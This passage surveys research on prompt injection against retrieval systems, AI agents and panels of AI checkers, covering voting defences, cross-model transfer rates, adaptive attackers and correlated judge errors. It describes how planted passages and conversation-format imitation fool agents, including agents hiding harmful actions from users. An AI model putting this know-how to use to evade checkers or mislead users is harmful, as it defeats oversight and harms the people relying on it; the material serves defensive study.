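### Voting on one passage at a time

If the model reads all ten search results together, one planted passage can affect how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question ten times, each time from a single passage, and says "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A program then counts the answers, so a planted passage controls at most one vote, whether it contains a false fact or an instruction.

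For questions with a fixed set of answers, this gives a guarantee. The leading answer is certain to win if

its lead among the good passages > the number of planted passages.

Suppose one of the ten passages is planted and the other nine vote 6 to 3 for the right answer. At worst, the planted passage votes for the runner-up, which makes the result 6 to 4. A second planted passage adds another bad vote and pushes a good passage out of the top ten. In the worst case, the lost passage supported the right answer.

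| Planted passages | Vote among the good passages | Worst final vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 3 | 6 to 4 |
| 2 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 5 |

With two planted passages, the vote can end in a tie, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attack with two passages could still fail, because the passages might not produce the votes the attacker wants.

Xiang and colleagues tested the vote on multiple-choice questions about recent news, using ten passages and the model Llama 2. Without an attack, the vote was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for ordinary retrieval. For 69 per cent of questions, they could guarantee a right answer whatever a single planted passage contained.

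Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same vote. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. The guarantee then covered only 26 to 38 per cent of short-answer questions, depending on the model and method. Answers also took about 1.2 to 3.7 times as long, depending on the task and method.

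The loss of accuracy is larger in some settings. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) tested the keyword version with GPT-4o-mini without an attack. The keyword version answered 71 per cent of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 77 per cent for ordinary retrieval. On written biographies, its quality score was 61 out of 100, compared with 81, because a list of keywords loses much of the detail in the passages.

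Their own method keeps more of that detail. The model again answers from each passage alone, and a second model looks for contradictions between the answers. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The answering model then reads the remaining passages together. With no attack, the method scored 76 per cent on the news questions and 80 per cent on the biographies. With an injected instruction in the top result, it scored 70 per cent on the news questions, against 49 per cent for ordinary retrieval. The method's proof assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are bad and that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction.

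Tan and colleagues compare combinations of passages instead of single answers, and rely on most combinations being clean, meaning they contain no planted passage. With two planted passages among ten, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, a majority, but with three, only 21 are. In one of their tests, with a fifth of the passages poisoned, the attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and accuracy was 71 per cent.

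All these methods depend on good passages outnumbering bad ones. When Xiang and colleagues allowed five of the ten passages to be bad, RobustRAG's guarantee covered no questions. An attacker may not need to plant many pages to reach that point, because each honest website or employee that repeats a false claim adds another vote for it. Some questions also have few useful passages. If only one genuine document in the company's index gives Harrow Paper's account number, the planted notice makes the vote 1 to 1, and the other eight passages don't help answer the question. Voting on isolated passages also works better for questions that one passage can answer than for those that require combining facts from several.

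Attackers can adapt to defences that compare passages. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the style and reasoning of their planted passages so that they didn't look alike, and used one of them to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer. They tested the attack against eight defences, including versions of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The attack matched or beat earlier ones in most settings, with the largest gains against defences that look for conflicts or clusters of similar passages.

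Giving each checker on a panel one of these defences would make it harder to fool with a few planted pages. But if the checkers share an index and six of the ten search results are planted, they all count the same six bad votes.

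## Whether an injection written for one model works on others

A planted passage that reaches every checker still has to fool each of them. A company that builds its panel on models from different developers expects a passage that fools one model to fail on the next. An injection transfers when it works on both one model and another. Researchers have measured transfer rates from almost zero to 90 per cent, and much of the variation comes from which attacks they reran and which models they compared.

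### What a transfer rate measures

To measure transfer, researchers collect attacks that succeeded on model A and run the same texts on model B. Then

transfer rate from A to B = attacks that succeed on both / attacks that succeed on A.

Suppose a thief tries 1,000 texts on two invoice checkers. Twenty fool checker A, 200 fool checker B and 15 fool both. The transfer rate is 75 per cent from A to B (15 of 20) but only 7.5 per cent from B to A (15 of 200), because fewer texts fool A.

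A high transfer rate can also mean that the target is easy to fool. A fair test compares it with the target's attack success rate, the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Twenty per cent of all the texts fool checker B, but 75 per cent of those that fool checker A also fool B, so the two checkers share a weakness. If 75 per cent of all the texts fooled B, the same transfer rate would be expected by chance.

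An attack that worked once may fail when repeated on the same model, so even an exact copy of that model would have a transfer rate below 100 per cent.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan organised with AI developers and with British and American government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. In one, an agent looks through its user's email for urgent messages, and the attacker wants it to mark a warning about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

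The participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues then took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and reran them on all 13 models and two others. For models that cannot read images, they left out the 230 attacks that required it. The attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent of the time against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, the highest rate. The table shows how the results depended on where an attack came from.

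| Attacks that had first succeeded on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that worked on the most resistant model also worked on the others about half the time or more, but attacks that worked on the most easily fooled model almost never worked on the most resistant one. An attack that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 was about as likely to work on some other models as it was to work on Opus again.

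One participant wrote 63 of the successful texts from a single template, changing a few words to suit each case. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. These totals don't show that any one text worked on all nine models, since 63 recorded successes can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of scenario and model. A thief with such a template would still need to find a version that got past all the checkers on one particular invoice.

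### How far to trust the Arena's figures

The reruns included only attacks that had already worked somewhere, so the 53 per cent for Qwen3 VL does not measure how it would handle an average attack. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which makes the collected attacks more alike than if separate people had written them for each model.

The range of 44 to 81 per cent comes from only 44 attacks, the number in the sample for Claude Opus 4.5. With so few attacks, a rate of 44 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and a wider one if the same person wrote several of them.

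The scenarios may also explain some of the transfer. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If any agent is easy to mislead in those 13, the successful attacks would also work well on other models, whatever their wording. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty would come from the scenario as well as the text. A fairer test would compare attacks written for different models within the same scenario.

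Other conditions made the attacks easier than usual. The attackers saw the whole conversation before writing, knew exactly which action to aim for, and faced no separate filters. Most models also ran without extended reasoning. The success rate of the rerun attacks on Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 35 per cent without reasoning and 30 per cent with it.

The range was lower in an earlier contest on Gray Swan's platform, in 2025. According to Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, 15 to 50 per cent of the attacks in that contest transferred between models.

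### Later rounds in 2026

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. No transfer results from these rounds appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces newer success rates on Gray Swan's benchmark for an attacker allowed up to 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, and between 20.0 and 43.9 per cent against three versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the benchmark.

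These figures only set an upper limit on how often the same text could fool two models. An attacker who had to fool both Claude Opus 5 and the strongest GPT-5.6 with the same text could succeed at most 2.0 per cent of the time. If the two models' failures were independent, the rate would be below 0.4 per cent, since the attempt that fooled one might not be the attempt that fooled the other. The actual rate depends on how often text that fools one model also fools the other, which the published scores don't measure.

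### The same attacks on every model

In the Arena, each model's attacks came from a separate search. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested six models on the same 630 injections. The models acted as agents carrying out everyday tasks on copies of sites such as Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on an element that led to the attacker's page.

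Of the 630 attacks, 80 (13 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 (43 per cent) against DeepSeek-R1. Of those that succeeded against GPT-5, 88.8 per cent also worked on DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0 per cent of those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5. Korgul and colleagues conclude that the attacks that work on the strongest model are roughly a subset of those that work on weaker ones.

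The difference between the two directions adds nothing to what the individual success rates already show. Both come from the same 71 attacks that fooled both models:

71 / 80 = 88.8 per cent, and 71 / 273 = 26.0 per cent.

When two models face identical attacks, the transfer rate into the weaker one is always higher, in exact proportion to how much more often it fails. The evidence of a shared weakness is that 71 attacks fooled both models, twice the roughly 35 expected if they failed independently. The correlation between their failures (phi) is 0.35, and the maximum for models with such different failure rates is 0.44.

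The overlap with another strong model was greater. Of the 128 attacks that worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, 72 also worked on GPT-5. If the two models' failures were independent, we would expect about 16 to work on both. Phi is 0.66 for this pair, and its maximum possible value is 0.76.

Some of this overlap comes from the page layout rather than the wording of the attacks. The test placed attacks in two kinds of page element, and one kind accounted for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures. Each task always used the same kind, so some tasks were harder for every model regardless of the wording. This distinction matters less to a company than to a researcher, because if all the company's checkers fail on the same documents, the thief gets paid either way.

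### Evidence from newer models

The models in TRAP date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection better. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026) found very little transfer when it replayed attacks on 14 current models from eight developers. People had written the attacks in a public contest to get money out of an AI payment agent. The main comparison used 2,809 attacks meant to make an agent pay someone outside its list of approved recipients.

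Ten attacks succeeded when the models received only the attacker's last message, and each worked on only one model. When the models received the whole series of messages, 73 attacks succeeded on at least one model.

| Number of models that fell for the attack | Attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 |
| 2 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 |

By these counts, an attack that fooled one model had on average about a 9 per cent chance of fooling any other model. That chance is low, but it is about 27 times the average success rate of about 0.35 per cent. Part of the increase arises because the failures were concentrated in the weaker models, while five of the 14 models never paid an unapproved recipient.

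A few people produced most of the 140 successes, and 67 came from one contest session. A group of 103 similar attacks fooled seven models between them, although no single attack fooled more than five. In the Arena, too, a group of similar texts fooled more models than any one text did.

Uchibeke's company develops a program that checks payments before an agent can make them, so it had no obvious reason to play down the models' failures. But the attackers spoke to the agent directly rather than planting text in documents. They also wrote their attacks for one live agent and did not need them to work elsewhere.

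In another part of the test, the models behaved much more alike. The agent's instructions allowed documented payments to one approved recipient, and 809 of 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to pay that recipient. Uchibeke doesn't count these as successful attacks, because the rules permitted the payments. But they show that the good models on a panel can all approve a request that breaks no stated rule, even if the person making it has no right to the money.

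Adaptive attacks do far better than fixed ones. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write injections against GPT-5.6 Terra, then tested it on six other models without further training. Given ten tries at each case, it succeeded in 21.8 per cent of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.3 per cent on GPT-6 Luna and 95.4 per cent on a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. A standard fixed attack never succeeded on these three models.

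The trained model's skill at writing attacks transferred here. The model could write a new text for each target and each attempt, so the results don't measure how often one document would have fooled two of the models at once. They do show that a panel's developers cannot assume it is safe just because a thief has no access to their particular models.

Updating a model may not help much either. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Muse Spark 1.2, where its success rate within ten tries was 82.3 per cent. On the next version, which Meta had reported to be more resistant, the rate was still 73.9 per cent.

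Reflection AI tried the same fixed message on 11 models with public weights. In one of its two tests, the message succeeded 45.4 per cent of the time on Inkling 1T and 38.6 per cent on GPT-OSS-120B, but not once in 560 attempts on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or GLM-5.3. When a short added policy told the agents to treat retrieved text as data, the highest rate fell to 11.6 per cent. A well-known injection can therefore work on one model and fail on another. However, a score of zero against it is weak evidence that a model is safe, as the trained attacker's results show.

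### From agents to judges and reviewers

Most of these experiments tested agents that act, whereas a checker only gives a verdict. Some of the Arena's scenarios resemble checking because they involve code review, content moderation and approval workflows, but its published transfer rates don't separate them from the rest.

The hidden text in papers submitted to ICML 2026 is more direct evidence about AI reviewers, because it was not written for any particular model. If two reviewers each follow it more than 80 per cent of the time, as most models did in the organisers' tests, then both must follow it in more than 60 per cent of cases, however their errors are related. An instruction to approve a bad paper might transfer less well between models than that harmless request.

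Hu and Qu's results suggest that an injection which makes one judge reject good work may transfer to other judges more readily than one that makes it approve bad work.

Uchibeke also had two AI judges read the transcripts of the payment attacks. Grok 4.6 recognised 99.1 per cent of the confirmed unpermitted payments, and Mistral Medium 3.5 recognised 64.4 per cent. At most 0.9 per cent could therefore have escaped both, even though both judges read the same hostile messages. This is encouraging for panels of mixed models, but the attackers were trying to fool the payment agent and had no reason to target a judge.

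### Comment and Control

A whole attack pattern can also transfer. "Comment and Control", a pattern disclosed in April 2026, affected coding agents from three vendors. The pattern was the same for all three, but the attacker's text reached each agent by a different route.

The case is evidence that separate companies can build the same weakness into their products, but not that one text planted in one place would have defeated all three agents at once. Whether one text can reach every model in a panel depends on the software around the models. Three agents with different entry points might never read the same hostile text, but three invoice checkers that receive the same file share an entry point by design.

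### Why injections transfer

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models share weaknesses because their developers train them in similar ways to follow instructions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is more cautious, writing in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that the widely successful attacks "potentially" exploit such weaknesses. The Arena's families of similar texts worked on models from several developers, which fits this explanation.

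Other results show that training affects resistance, but not that similar training causes attacks to transfer. Models with similar scores on a difficult science test had very different attack success rates in the Arena, and the correlation between the two measures was weak and not statistically significant. Resistance was more closely related to the developer, with the Claude and GPT models generally doing best. Of the rerun attacks, 16 per cent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a weakness that many models share need not be permanent.

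There is better evidence for a narrower cause, which is that models rely on similar formats to mark who is speaking in a conversation. *CounterSteer* (2026) reran attacks from an earlier public challenge on two unrelated models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B. Without added defences, 62 attacks fooled both models, compared with the 8 expected if their failures were independent. Attacks that imitated the format of a conversation made up 90 to 97 per cent of the successful attacks on each model. Such strategies were also among the most successful in the Arena reruns.

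This weakness can be reduced without changing the model. The challenge's instructions had included two simple defences, and with both in place *CounterSteer* measured a transfer rate of 7.0 per cent. Removing both raised the rate to 25.4 per cent, while either one alone kept it close to 7.0 per cent.

Another proposed cause is that models trained on overlapping text form similar internal representations of the same sentence, so a text that misleads one would tend to mislead the others. The transfer rates from the Arena and TRAP cannot test this idea because they measure only the models' behavior. Researchers could test it by giving different instruction training to models with the same initial training. If attacks still transferred between them, shared representations would become the more likely explanation.

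Which models a company should choose depends partly on which explanation is right. If instruction training is the cause, models from developers with different methods should make a better panel, but if the cause is text that nearly all developers use, changing developers will help less.

### What the asymmetry means for a panel

Suppose a thief sends 10,000 different injected invoices to a company whose best checker misses 0.5 per cent of them, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, so 50 get through. The company then adds a checker that misses 8.5 per cent on its own, and requires both to approve each payment. If the checkers failed independently, about four invoices would get past both. At the Arena's transfer rates of 44 to 81 per cent, between 22 and 40 would.

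The second checker therefore stops between a fifth and just over half of what the first one missed, although from its own score we would expect it to stop more than nine-tenths. The same pair looks much better in the other order, because most of the panel's protection comes from its stronger member. The weaker checker alone would let through 850 invoices, and adding the stronger one stops at least 810 of them.

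The Arena's rates come from agents and selected attacks, so they illustrate the effect but do not predict it. They also don't show how much protection a third checker would add. If two weaker checkers each fail on 81 per cent of the attacks that beat the strongest, at least 62 per cent of those attacks beat all three. If each fails on 44 per cent, the share that beats all three could be anywhere from zero to 44 per cent.

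Attacks rarely beat the strongest checker, but a success rate of 0.5 per cent still means about one success in 200 attempts. A rate that low protects a company well against a thief who can send only a few invoices and never learns the result, but much less well against one who can practise on the same model elsewhere and send the company only what worked.

Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL also worked on other vulnerable models 25 to 64 per cent of the time, but never on Claude Opus 4.5. On a panel of two vulnerable models and one resistant one, such an attack could win a majority vote by fooling both vulnerable models. The resistant model would stop it if each model had a veto.

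The model with the best score is also not always the best second checker. In TRAP, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 30 per cent of all attacks and Claude Sonnet 3.7 for 20 per cent. But of the 80 attacks that fooled GPT-5, Gemini resisted 17 and Claude only 8, so Gemini would have been the better second checker for GPT-5 on these attacks. A company can look for this "tailored diversity", which Littlewood and Strigini recommend, by testing each candidate on the attacks that beat its best checker.

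## How often checkers miss the same cases when nobody attacks them

Most bad payments involve no attack. An agent misreads a total, pays an invoice twice or confuses two suppliers with similar names, and the checkers should catch the mistake. Researchers have tested AI judges from different developers on exam questions, fact-checking and proposed computer commands, and found that they share many of their errors even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

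### Different models, same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models agreed 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

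The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched. In the researchers' regression on Helm, the predicted match rate was 60 per cent for a pair of average accuracy and about 74 per cent for a pair in which both models were one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer added only about two percentage points. A company that picks the best model from each of three developers may therefore get three models that make unusually similar mistakes.

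Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The few questions that strong models still get wrong may also be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, which would make strong models agree more.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, each marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

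A checker that only approves or rejects can be wrong about a bad payment in just one way, by approving it, so two checkers that both err always agree. For such checkers, phi is a better measure than agreement when both err, because it reflects how often they err on the same cases.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair.

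The average phi between two judges was 0.391. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics. Suppose each judge scores 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, each score has variance *v*, and every pair of judges has the same phi. The variance of the average of *k* scores combines *k* variances of *v* with *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of phi × *v*, all divided by *k*², so

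variance of the average = *v* × (1 + (*k* − 1) × phi) / *k*.

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be *v* / *n*. The panel is worth the value of *n* that makes the two equal:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × phi).

Nine judges with an average correlation (phi) of 0.391 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, while five count as 1.96. As the number of judges grows, the total approaches 1 / phi, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same average correlation can't bring the panel to three votes.

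The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though nobody could have picked that member without knowing the answers. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items but were wrong on 29 of them. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average phi to 0.456.

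Kohli estimates that ten human answers per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people because the same pool of human answers determined what counted as right.

Larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on questions from the same three collections and found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, though that panel still beat every one of its members. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 within juries of copies of one model.

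The table applies the formula to three checkers. The correlations come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

| Three checkers | Measured correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*) | 0.66–0.97 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Same model family (Kohli, *SynthAVE*) | 0.44–0.53 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Different model families (Kohli, *SynthAVE*) | 0.34–0.39 | 1.7–1.8 |

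Effective votes reflect errors of every kind, but a company worried about bad payments cares most about misses. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured only misses. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in true claims, then asked three small models from different developers whether the altered claims were true. The average phi between the models' misses was 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. All three models accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as they would if their misses were independent for changed numbers, and 18 times as often for changed names. These multiples can differ so much despite similar phi values because the rate expected under independence falls quickly as each model's misses become rarer.

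### A different model or a more accurate one

Checkers whose errors are less correlated can still miss as many of the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with public weights on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

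The phi formula for the joint miss rate explains why. Suppose two invoice checkers each miss 10.5 per cent of bad payments.

| Change | Miss rate of each checker | Phi | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 0.36 | 4.5% |
| Use a different model family | 10.5% | 0.26 | 3.5% |
| Halve each checker's misses | 5.25% | 0.36 | 2.1% |
| Remove the correlation | 10.5% | 0 | 1.1% |

Replacing one checker with a model from a different family helps, but a slightly worse replacement can cancel the gain. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, mostly because some models were far more accurate than others.

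A company can sometimes make its panel of judges both more accurate and more diverse. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. The best replacements ranked only between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This happened because the judges they replaced had mostly duplicated the others. The gain is small, and finding the replacements required labelled test cases.

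The case in the last row of the table would help most, but none of these studies found a pair of model families with a correlation close to zero. To get a correlation that low, a company may need a checker that isn't a language model.

### Two AI judges, or one judge and a set of rules

Yang compared AI judges with a rule-based program as checkers of AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database or uploading a password to a public site. The program had 174 rules, each of which searched the text of the proposed action for a pattern. The four main judges were a GPT model and three Claude models. Of 1,119 labelled actions, 560 were dangerous enough that a checker should block them. The table shows two of the pairs of checkers.

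| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% (6 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) | 1.32 |
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% (8 actions) | 1.3% (7 actions) | 2.06 |

The rules alone missed more than Claude Haiku did, but they were a much better partner for Claude Opus.

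The last column gives the number of independent checkers, or layers, that would have the same joint miss rate. Both Claude models missed 59 of the 560 actions, so the value for that pair is

ln(29/560) / ln(59/560) = −2.96 / −2.25 = 1.32.

The rules and Claude Opus have different miss rates, so the calculation uses their geometric mean, 11.9 per cent:

ln(7/560) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 = 2.06.

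A result above 2 means that the pair shared slightly fewer misses than independence predicts, though with only seven joint misses the difference could easily be chance. Equivalent layers suit a panel in which any checker can veto, because they describe how often all the checkers fail at once, whereas effective votes describe the variability of an average vote.

The minimum is 1 only if both checkers miss equally often. If one is much weaker, the value can be well above 1 even when the weaker checker misses every case the stronger one misses. Yang therefore reports each value beside its minimum, which is 1.06 for the rules and Claude Opus.

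The other pairs followed the same pattern. Any two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus any one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. In a separate test on two of the three collections of actions, a GPT judge and a DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26 layers, about the same as two Claude models.

Some of these figures depend on whether a verdict of "review", which passes the decision to a person, counts as a catch or a miss. The GPT judge gave that verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate across all 560 was 1.4 per cent with "review" counted as a catch and 9.8 per cent with it counted as a miss. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, although the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. A company should count "review" as a catch only if someone actually reviews the payment.

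Yang also measured what a new checker adds to three judges. For each of the four possible trios, the study counted the dangerous actions that all three judges missed and the added checker stopped. When "review" counted as a miss, the rules stopped a total of 86 across the four trios, and a fourth judge stopped 22. When "review" counted as a catch, the rules stopped 31 and a fourth judge stopped 21.

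A checker's individual score did not predict how much it added to the others. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule-based program's own miss rate fell from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The new rules stopped no further actions, because judges in every trio already caught the additional actions the program now caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions when used alone, yet it stopped 9 that had got past a trio.

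A rule matches text without interpreting it, so a familiar dangerous command triggers it even when the surrounding explanation sounds reasonable. That may be why its misses differ from an AI judge's. Adding a different kind of AI judge may not offer the same benefit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models and found that the two kinds of judge made correlated errors too. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

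### Where the rules help less

The rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and added rules after seeing failures on another. The rules missed about 6 per cent of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. They missed 46 of 87, or 53 per cent, in the third, which covered cloud services, databases and other areas that the rules were not designed for.

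A partner that misses 53 per cent lets through about half of what the judge misses, even if their errors are independent. A program that checks totals and dates would have the same limit for the invoice company, because it would miss a correct-looking invoice for goods nobody ordered.

Yang then tested the rules and the three judges on 558 risky commands that another research team had collected. The rules missed 431, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. The rules' misses now overlapped noticeably with the judges'. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs that included the rules scored slightly under 0.5, and pairs of judges scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

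Even on the original collections, the study did not establish that the rules and judges were independent. It found no significant correlation, but the data were also compatible with a moderate one, and no pair passed a formal test of independence after correction for multiple comparisons. No one in these tests wrote actions to evade the rules, so the results provide little evidence about dependence under attack.

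### Hard cases or similar models

Checkers may miss the same cases because some cases are hard for any checker, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or because similar training has made language models alike. Results differ widely among studies that try to separate the two causes.

Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns as the real ones but made their errors independently. The simulated panel was right on about 94 per cent of the items, 22 percentage points more than the real panel. Item difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators, explained only 6.8 per cent of that gap, or 13.5 per cent on a finer scale.

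Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reached nearly the opposite result. Garg had also worked on the study with Kim, and the new study reanalysed answers from the same two leaderboards. It used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the models' answers. Once the analysis allowed questions to differ in difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

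| Study | What makes a case difficult | What the study tries to explain | Share explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | People disagree about it | The panel's lower accuracy than an independent panel's | 7–14% |
| Yang | Other checkers miss it | Two judges' excess joint misses | 32–62% |
| Jo and colleagues | Many models get it wrong | Correlation between models' errors | Most of it |

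These results can all be correct, because the studies define difficulty differently. Suppose an account number had two swapped digits that most clerks would notice but most language models would overlook. The case is easy by Kohli's definition, so the shared miss counts as evidence that the models are alike, but it is hard by the other two definitions, so difficulty explains the miss.

Yang's estimate also depends on which other checkers define difficulty. When the two remaining AI judges defined it, difficulty explained 54 to 62 per cent of the excess. Adding the rules lowered the range to 32 to 48 per cent, because the cases the rules miss are a poor guide to which cases are hard for a language model.

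Jo and colleagues warn that their result does not prove that models are independent. They prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty can explain away any correlation. OpenAI's models appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone, because whatever they all got wrong counted as hard, but the correlation appeared once other developers' models were included. On one leaderboard, they also found clusters of models with a common origin, which suggests that some of the similarity is real. For Helm, they could not tell whether difficulty or real similarity was the explanation.

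Faulty answer keys could also make models appear to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test where 15 small models made rough estimates of quantities. The models tended to err on the same items and in the same direction. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the key's answers, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

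The cause of these shared misses affects what the company should do about them, though not how many bad payments get through for a fixed panel and a fixed mix of invoices. If cases are hard because the checkers lack information, better evidence may help more than another model. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges a trusted reference for each claim, the cases in which all three accepted a false claim disappeared. That was a best case, since every reference was correct and relevant. If cases are hard for language models but easy for people or programs, the company should add a person or a program.

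### What better vote-weighting recovers

Common alternatives to a simple majority vote give more weight to accurate judges or estimate each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. Kohli found that such methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges erred independently. On the main set of questions, weighting by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent, even though the weights came from items with known answers. A method that used the correlations between judges closed 21 per cent of the gap on one task but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

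A more elaborate method, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), models the dependence directly. It assumes that judges' scores reflect both the quality of an answer and shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. It looks for groups of judges whose scores move together, separates the underlying factors and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the quality factor. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced errors by up to 26.8 per cent.

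The method has to identify which factor is quality. By default, one version picks the factor that causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If a shared bias affects the judges' scores more than quality does, this version will pick the bias instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that is a risk.

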